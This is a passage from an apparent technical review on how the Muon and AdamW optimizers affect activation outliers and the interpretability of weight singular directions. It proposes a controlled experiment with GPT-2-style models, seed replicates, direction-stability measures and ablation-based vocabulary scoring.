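Muon alone lowered the excess kurtosis by only 13%, at the same perplexity. Adding one of the two architectural changes lowered it to 67 or 703, depending on the change. A version that also used Muon for the embeddings still had an excess kurtosis of 361. Only the full recipe kept it near zero throughout training, including in a run of one trillion tokens. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) rightly cautions that the optimizer's contribution must be separated from the architecture's. These results suggest that replacing Adam in the hidden layers is not enough, because large coordinates that form in one part of the network can spread to the rest.

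Other comparisons are mixed. *S2D* (2026) reports large activation outliers in vision models under both AdamW and Muon. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), activation kurtosis was lower under Muon than under Adam on four benchmarks but slightly higher on another. The weight distributions were nearly identical under the two optimizers. Standard Muon may reduce the outliers, but it doesn't reliably remove them.

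Activation outliers can affect the weighted SVD described earlier. In a vector of width 1,280, one coordinate 20 times the typical size supplies about 24% of the squared length, so the top weighted direction could mostly describe that coordinate. Comparisons of optimizers that use weighted directions should also report activation kurtosis, since one optimizer's directions might be easier to interpret because its activations lack a large coordinate, not because its weight spectrum is different.

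### A matched experiment

Researchers could run a first test without any new training by using the released checkpoints of Moonlight and its AdamW counterpart. They could compute the gaps between singular values in both models and compare the models' vocabulary readings. However, the two models differ in quality, and a single pair can't show how much the results vary between runs. A small controlled experiment could address both problems.

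It could use a 12-layer GPT-2-style model of width 768, with a single scale in each normalization layer and AdamW for the embeddings and output layer in every run. There would be four training methods, each with five random seeds:

- AdamW;
- Muon with the same number of tokens;
- Muon with fewer tokens and a complete learning-rate schedule, chosen to finish at AdamW's loss;
- a variant that raises the momentum's singular values to the power ½, also finishing at AdamW's loss.

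The third method separates the effect of the optimizer from the effect of a better model. The fourth should produce weight spectra less flat than Muon's, so it would show whether the readings change gradually with flatness. Researchers should subtract what is left of the initial weights before computing any SVD.

The next step is to measure how stable the singular directions are. 95% of the way through each run, the researchers would make two copies of the model and train them to the end on different batches. The difference between the two final versions of a weight matrix is a realistic change E. For each singular direction, they would record the angle between its two versions and the gap to the nearest other singular value, divided by ‖E‖₂. They would then repeat the measurement for the subspaces spanned by groups of ten neighbouring directions.

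To test the vocabulary readings without relying on human judgement, the researchers would delete one direction at a time and find the 200 tokens whose scores fall most on held-out text. The reading's score is the share of its top 20 tokens that appear among those 200. One baseline uses random directions. A stricter one randomly rotates the directions within each group of ten neighbours, which changes the individual directions but keeps the subspace they span. If the original singular vectors score no better than these rotations, the SVD has found at most a meaningful subspace. The researchers would also record how much each deletion raises the loss, and check whether singular values or activation-weighted values better predict the increase.

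Finally, they would train two transcoders with different seeds on each model and count how many features appear in both. This would show whether sparse methods lose less than the SVD when the weight spectrum becomes flatter.

If small gaps cause the worse readings, AdamW and Muon directions with the same ratio of gap to change should be equally stable and score equally well. Muon would just have more directions with a low ratio. If Muon's readings are worse even at the same ratio, something else must be the cause, perhaps how the network distributes concepts among heads. And if Muon's top directions score as well as AdamW's but its bulk directions score no better than the rotated baseline, researchers could keep using the top directions and read the rest as subspaces or with sparse methods.
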